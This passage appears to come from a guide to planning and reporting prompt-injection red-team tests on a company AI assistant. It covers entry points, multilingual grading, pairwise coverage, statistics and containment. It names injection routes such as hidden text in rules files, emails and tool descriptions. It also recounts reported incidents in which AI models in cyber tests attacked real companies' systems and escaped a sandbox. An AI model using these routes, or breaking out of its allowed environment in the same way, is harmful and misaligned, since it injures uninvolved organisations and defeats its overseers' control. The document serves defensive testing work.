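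#### Re-grading a sample

Speakers of each language should re-grade a sample of the replies in that language without seeing the automated grader's decisions or the model's name. The sample should include replies the grader approved as well as ones it flagged.

Suppose an automated grader flags 40 of 400 Thai replies as harmful, which gives an attack success rate of 10%. A Thai speaker checks all 40 and agrees with 36. The speaker then checks a random 90 of the other 360 and finds that nine, or 10%, are harmful. That suggests about 36 harmful replies among the 360, for an estimated total of 72 out of 400. The corrected success rate is 18%. Because this estimate relies on a sample of only 90 replies that the grader did not flag, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 25%.

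A second speaker should grade part of the same sample. If the two speakers often disagree, the team needs clearer grading rules before it can conclude that the automated grader is wrong. Vij and colleagues also recommend trying different grader models and writing the grading instructions in different languages.

#### Reporting the results

The Forum advises against combining all languages into a single score, and says that teams should validate an automated grader separately for each language. A useful report would list the following for each one:

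- the shares of successful attacks, refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies
- the share of harmless partner tests that the model answered properly
- how the team produced the tests, and who checked them
- the number of replies that speakers re-graded
- the agreement between the speakers and the automated grader, with kappa
- the shares of harmful replies that the grader missed and of harmless ones that it flagged
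- the agreement between the two speakers

If the grader misses half of the harmful replies in Japanese and almost none in English, the two raw success rates aren't comparable. The team can correct them using the speakers' results, as in the Thai example, or have speakers grade all the Japanese replies.

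## How to extend a playbook

Some attacks depend on a combination of techniques, such as a hidden instruction in a rules file. A team that added hidden text, configuration files and new languages to its playbook as three separate sets of tests would miss these attacks. A single table can list every combination, but it soon grows too large to test in full, so the team also needs a way to choose which combinations to test.

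1. List the entry points.
2. Choose a published list of attack techniques.
3. Choose the languages.
4. Mark the combinations that are impossible.
5. Rank the rest by exposure and harm.
6. Choose a sample.
7. Run the tests in a sealed environment.
8. Grade the results.
9. Keep successful attacks as regression tests, which the team repeats after changes to the system.
10. Report what the team did not test.

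OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to define their minimum coverage before they start. A team that waits for the results can set the minimum low enough to make its existing work look sufficient.

### Building the table

In this invented example, a team is testing a company assistant that answers staff questions, reads their email, and can send messages and edit shared documents. The assistant has six entry points. The team scores each one from 1 to 3 for exposure (how easily an outsider can put text there) and for harm (the worst the assistant might do after reading it), then multiplies the two scores.

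| Entry point | Who can write to it | Exposure | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Uploaded documents | Staff, often with files from outside | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Company wiki | Any employee | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tool descriptions | Outside suppliers | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared rules file | A few administrators | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chat box | The user | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For agents, OWASP AI Exchange suggests judging severity by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. The rules file gets a 3 for harm because it affects every later session.

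Multiplying the scores is a rough method. It ranks the rules file near the bottom because few people can edit it, although one malicious edit would affect the whole company. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare but severe outcomes just because testers seldom see them. The team therefore sets aside part of its budget for severe cases, even where exposure is low.

The team uses PIAtlas's list of 34 techniques, records its version, and tests one of the obfuscation techniques with invisible characters. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the list will grow as researchers catalogue new techniques, so the same tests will cover a smaller share of it next year.

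A longer list of techniques isn't necessarily better. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a tool from their company, Dreadnode, that offers more than 45 attacks and 450 ways to transform a prompt. With 450 transformations instead of the 34 techniques, this assistant's table would have 32,400 combinations. The tool can choose and run attacks automatically, but the team would still have to explain which combinations it left out.

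The team chooses 12 languages based on its users, likely attackers and known weaknesses. The table now has 34 × 6 × 12 = 2,448 cells, each a combination of one technique, one entry point and one language. Testing each cell ten times would take 24,480 runs.

#### Impossible combinations

Some cells are impossible. For example, if the software that stores tool descriptions accepts only basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, the descriptions can't contain invisible characters. That rules out 12 cells, one for each language, and leaves 2,436. The other Arabic cells remain, because an attacker can write Arabic in Latin letters.

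The team should confirm each exclusion by sending a harmless test character and checking what the software stores. The team should not exclude a cell just because a filter is supposed to block the attack, since the test is meant to check whether the filter works.

Unimportant cells need a separate label. OWASP AI Exchange suggests removing attacks whose success the organisation would accept, but keeping them on file in case its circumstances or risk tolerance change. For example, the company may not care if an employee gets the assistant to write a limerick, but it would care if it later opened the assistant to customers and one of them did the same.

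### Testing every pair

Pairwise testing makes a table like this manageable by covering every pair of values at least once, instead of every full combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, gives the example of a program that must work with three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. That makes 72 combinations, but ten tests can cover every pair, such as each browser with each database.

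For the assistant, every technique has to be tested in every language. Each test covers one such pair, so the team needs at least 34 × 12 = 408 tests. At ten runs each, that is 4,080 runs, a sixth of the number for the full table.

Finding the smallest possible set is a hard mathematical problem in general. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* describes tools that produce nearly optimal sets and can leave out impossible combinations. With only three lists, the team can do it in a spreadsheet:

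- Put the techniques in 34 rows and the languages in 12 columns.
- Fill the first row with the six entry points in order, then repeat them.
- Start each new row one entry point further along.

Each entry point then appears twice with each technique and at least five times with each language. Two squares combine invisible characters with tool descriptions, which is impossible, so the team changes the entry point in both squares to the wiki.

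#### What pairwise testing misses

Pairwise testing works well when most failures depend on only one or two conditions. For example, a router might fail only when it uses a certain protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, 67% of failures depended on a single value, 93% on no more than two and 98% on no more than three. But in a web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that only about 40% of failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name.

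The 2010 guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. LogiGear Magazine describes a medical device error that occurred only when four conditions were met, including that exactly 31 days had passed. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that testing all combinations of four to six values caught every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but this approach isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

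The pairwise set might miss a failure that needs three conditions. Suppose the company assistant has a filter that removes invisible characters from emails and uploads but not from the rules file, and the model ignores hidden instructions in English but follows them in Indonesian. The attack then works only when the text is hidden, in the rules file and in Indonesian. The pairwise set includes each pair of those conditions, but it has only 408 of the 2,448 cells, so the chance that it includes all three together is one in six.

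It is also unclear how well the NIST figures apply to language models. They come from ordinary software, which usually fails every time the triggering conditions are met, whereas a model may fail on one run in ten under the same conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* describes a project with Virginia Tech to adapt these methods to AI, but gives no comparable failure counts for language models.

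#### When to test the whole table instead

Pairwise testing saves less than it seems to if the team repeats every test. Running each of 408 cells six times takes 2,448 runs, as many as running every cell of the full table once.

| Failure | Six runs in each of 408 cells | One run in each of 2,448 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on technique and language; works 30% of the time | 88% chance of finding it | 88% |
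| Needs one exact cell; works 30% of the time | 15% | 30% |
| Needs one exact cell; works every time | 17% | 100% |

If setting up a new cell takes no more work than running an old one again, the team should spread its runs over the whole table. Pairwise testing is useful when each cell takes work to set up, such as adding a page to the wiki and waiting for the search index to update. At five minutes per cell, 408 cells take 34 hours to set up and 2,448 take 204 hours.

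Pairwise testing saves many more tests when the table has more dimensions. For example, the team might test the assistant with and without supervision, and with and without code execution. The full table would grow to 9,792 cells, but 408 tests could still cover every pair.

### What ten clean runs show

Ten failed attacks in a row look reassuring but leave room for a serious weakness. For an attack with a true success rate of *p*, setting the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% gives the highest rate that *n* clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

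*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A team needs 59 runs with no successes to show that an attack works less than 5% of the time. Doing that for all 2,448 cells would take 144,432 runs.

Even the 26% figure can mislead in a large table. If all 408 pairwise cells had a true success rate of 26%, about 20 would still show no successes in ten runs.

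Combining results from several cells gives a lower upper limit on the success rate, but only for the average across those cells. Each technique appears in 12 pairwise cells, so ten runs per cell give 120 runs per technique. If all 120 fail, the technique's average success rate is probably below 2.5%. But a technique that worked 26% of the time in Indonesian and never in the other 11 languages would average only 2.2%.

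The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Some systems always choose the most likely next word, as the Qwen model did in Damianakis and Psounis's experiments. Repeating the same text on such a system will normally give the same reply, so ten runs may provide little more information than one. On systems whose replies vary, repeating one text shows how often that text works, but another wording of the same technique might work more often.

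### Spending the budget in two stages

Suppose the company can afford 6,000 runs. The team first looks for weak cells across the table, then attacks those cells much harder.

| Stage | Work | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 pairwise cells, five runs each | 2,040 |
| 1 | 24 severe combinations, brought up to 59 runs each | 1,396 |
| 2 | Adaptive attacks on 20 cells, 100 attempts each | 2,000 |
| 2 | Open-ended attacks that don't fit the table | 300 |
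| After repairs | Retests | 264 |

Five runs are often enough to find a weak cell, though they can't show that a cell is safe. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. Ten runs per cell would raise that to 97% but add 2,040 runs in total, more than all the runs set aside for adaptive attacks.

The 24 severe combinations make up for the main weakness of pairwise testing. The team decides that hidden text would do the most damage in the rules file and in incoming email, so it tests hidden text in both places in all 12 languages. The pairwise set already includes four of these combinations, so 20 are new. One of the 24 is the Indonesian case described above, which the pairwise set had only a one-in-six chance of including.

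For the second stage, the team picks 15 cells where an attack succeeded or came close, such as when the assistant tried to send a message but a separate control blocked it. It also picks five cells at random from those with no successes. If the adaptive attacker breaks several of these five, a lack of successes in the first stage is weak evidence that a cell is secure.

AutoPI's results support starting with a broad sweep and then refining the attacks. On AgentDojo, trying each sub-technique once, after the benchmark's own attack, broke 24.4% of scenarios with 26 techniques. The full sweep, which also rewrote the failed attempts, broke 42.9% with 31 techniques and used about three times as much compute. The version that only rewrote the benchmark's attack found 20 techniques in its first 100 attempts and no new ones in the next 500.

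However, AutoPI rewrote every attack that failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20 cells is the right number or how best to choose them. Damianakis and Psounis leave the choice of strategy to future work. They also used only one technique at a time, although real attacks often combine several. The 34 techniques form 561 pairs, so testing every pair with six entry points and 12 languages would take 40,392 cells. The second stage is a more practical place to look for combinations, because an adaptive attacker can mix techniques.

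### Keeping the tests contained

Agent tests give a model tools and a reason to use them, so a mistake in the set-up can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in July.

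In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the three organisations didn't know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

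These exercises tested hacking skills, and the models ran without the safeguards that the public versions have. An ordinary company assistant is much less likely to break into anything. But an assistant tested on live systems could email a real customer or overwrite a real document.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for its outside testers:

- Run tests with no internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation.
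- Have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- Make sure each task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way.
- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop any that goes outside its limits.

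Set-up mistakes seem fairly common. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no escapes from its sandbox software but found several configuration errors that models had used. None led to a breach of outside systems.

For the company assistant, the team can replace every destination with one it controls: a mail server that accepts messages but never delivers them, a copy of the wiki and test versions of the tools. It can also replace real passwords with fake ones. Before each session, a script inside the environment tries every route the assistant could use to reach an outside server the team owns. If any attempt gets through, the team doesn't start the session.

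OWASP AI Exchange advises testing with the same model, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the real product. Anthropic's advice about written limits can conflict with this, because an extra instruction not to contact outsiders might help the assistant resist an injection. It is probably best to keep the assistant's prompt unchanged and enforce the limits through the network and the monitor. If the team uses another model as the attacker, that model should get written limits.

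Checking the configuration can't rule out an unknown flaw in the test environment itself, which is partly why the monitor is there. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through such a flaw and then reached Hugging Face's systems.

### Running and grading

Before any attacks, the team should confirm that each control works in normal use. Otherwise, as OWASP AI Exchange points out, testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. For the wiki, the team also adds the test page in the usual way and checks that a search returns it.

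More tests also mean more grading, and the first stage of this plan produces 3,436 results in 12 languages. Kuhn and colleagues observe that 1,000 test inputs are little help to a tester who doesn't know the right outputs.

Marker files like those in the configuration test solve much of this problem, because a program can check for them even when the test is in Indonesian or Arabic. Speakers of the language still have to grade tests where the harm is in the wording of the reply.

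Speakers of each language also have to check the translations. Each of the 34 techniques needs one text per language, which makes 374 translations across the 11 languages other than English. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 12 and a half hours in total. The same texts work for every entry point, so adding a seventh would need few new translations.

### Regression tests and retests

When an attack succeeds, the team records the exact text, entry point, language, software versions and success rate. It repeats the attack after a fix and after later changes to the system.

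The lower an attack's original success rate, the more times the team needs to rerun it after a repair. If the attack worked 30% of the time, nine failures in a row are good evidence that the repair had an effect, because they would occur only 4% of the time if the repair had done nothing. If it worked 3% of the time, the team needs 99 failures in a row for similar evidence.

Passing old tests doesn't prove that a defence is good. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on an unprotected agent and replayed each once, unchanged, against three defences. Across 351 scenarios, 7.7% of the attacks succeeded against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. These are minimum figures, because an attacker who adapted to each defence might do better. The team should therefore also rerun its adaptive attacker after a major repair.

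The same three defences reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. A regression set without harmless tasks would measure only the improvement in security.

Incidents should produce new tests too. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in the July incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

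| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | The regression tests and the first stage |
| New filter or text extractor | Hidden text and all languages at the entry points it handles |
| New tool or changed tool description | All techniques through tool descriptions |
| New country or group of users | The languages they use |
| New technique on the published list | That technique in every language |
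| Incident | The regression tests, plus a new test based on the incident |
| No known change for six months | The regression tests and a new pairwise set |

Each new pairwise set should contain different cells from the earlier ones. In the spreadsheet described above, the team can move every entry point one step along the list. Doing this five times produces five more sets, which together with the original include every cell. A team that runs one set every six months would cover the whole table in two and a half years. The system will have changed by then, so the combined results won't describe any single version.

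### The checklist objection

A team with a coverage table may be tempted to fill it in with as few tests as possible. The company could try all 34 techniques in English through the chat box, one plain command through each of the other five entry points and one plain command in each of the other 11 languages. After those 50 tests, it could truthfully claim that it had tested every technique, entry point and language. Managers might find that claim more convincing than a report without a table, even though the team had tested only 2% of the cells.

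Measuring pair coverage deals with part of this problem. The three lists form 684 pairs: 408 of a technique and a language, 204 of a technique and an entry point, and 72 of a language and an entry point. The 50 tests cover 101 of these pairs, or 15%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes measures of this kind that work for any set of tests, including one not designed for pairwise coverage, so a company can measure its existing playbook before adding to it.

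The table should also contain numbers instead of ticks. "No successes in five runs" is harder to misread than a tick, especially if the table also shows that the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

But a team can fill in every number honestly and still run poor attacks. If a badly written fake system notice fails 59 times, the team learns little about what a skilled attacker could do with the same technique. The adaptive attacks on five randomly chosen clean cells help check for this, and the check would be stronger if someone outside the team chose the cells.

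The table also can't include a technique that nobody has listed. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that another classification would give different coverage figures. The 300 open-ended runs are for ideas that don't fit the table, and testers shouldn't have to fill any cells with them. They could use some for long conversations, because OWASP AI Exchange warns that an assistant may resist a single message but give way by the tenth turn.

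The objection is therefore a good reason not to use coverage as a pass mark or a target for staff, but a weaker reason to leave out the table, because the gaps would remain and readers would have no way to see them.

### A model coverage statement

The company could publish the following statement with its test results. The results in this example are invented, but the numbers of tests come from the plan above.

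> In September 2026, the red team tested version 4.2 of the staff assistant with the same model, prompts, filters and permissions that staff use. The plan included 34 techniques from PIAtlas, six entry points and 12 languages, which make 2,448 combinations, 12 of them impossible. The team tested 428 of the other 2,436 (18%), covering every possible pair of technique and language, technique and entry point, and language and entry point. It ran 24 combinations with hidden text 59 times each and the other 404 five times each. Attacks succeeded at least once in 31 of the 404 combinations and in two of the 24. Those two used hidden text in the rules file, in Indonesian and in Turkish. The company has repaired this flaw, and both attacks then failed in 59 further runs. Where all 59 runs failed, the tested text probably works less than 5% of the time. Where all five runs failed, it could still work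 up to 45% of the time. An adaptive attacker made 100 attempts on each of 20 combinations and succeeded in 13 of the 15 that the team considered weak and in one of five that had shown no successes, so a combination with no successes may still be insecure. The team did not test the remaining 2,008 combinations, other languages, images or speech, and it tried long conversations and combinations of techniques only in a few open-ended tests. A program checked the assistant's actions. Speakers of all 12 languages checked the test texts and graded the replies where the harm lay in the wording. The test environment had no internet access, which the team confirmed before every session. The team will test again when the model, filters, tools or languages change, and no later than March 2027.
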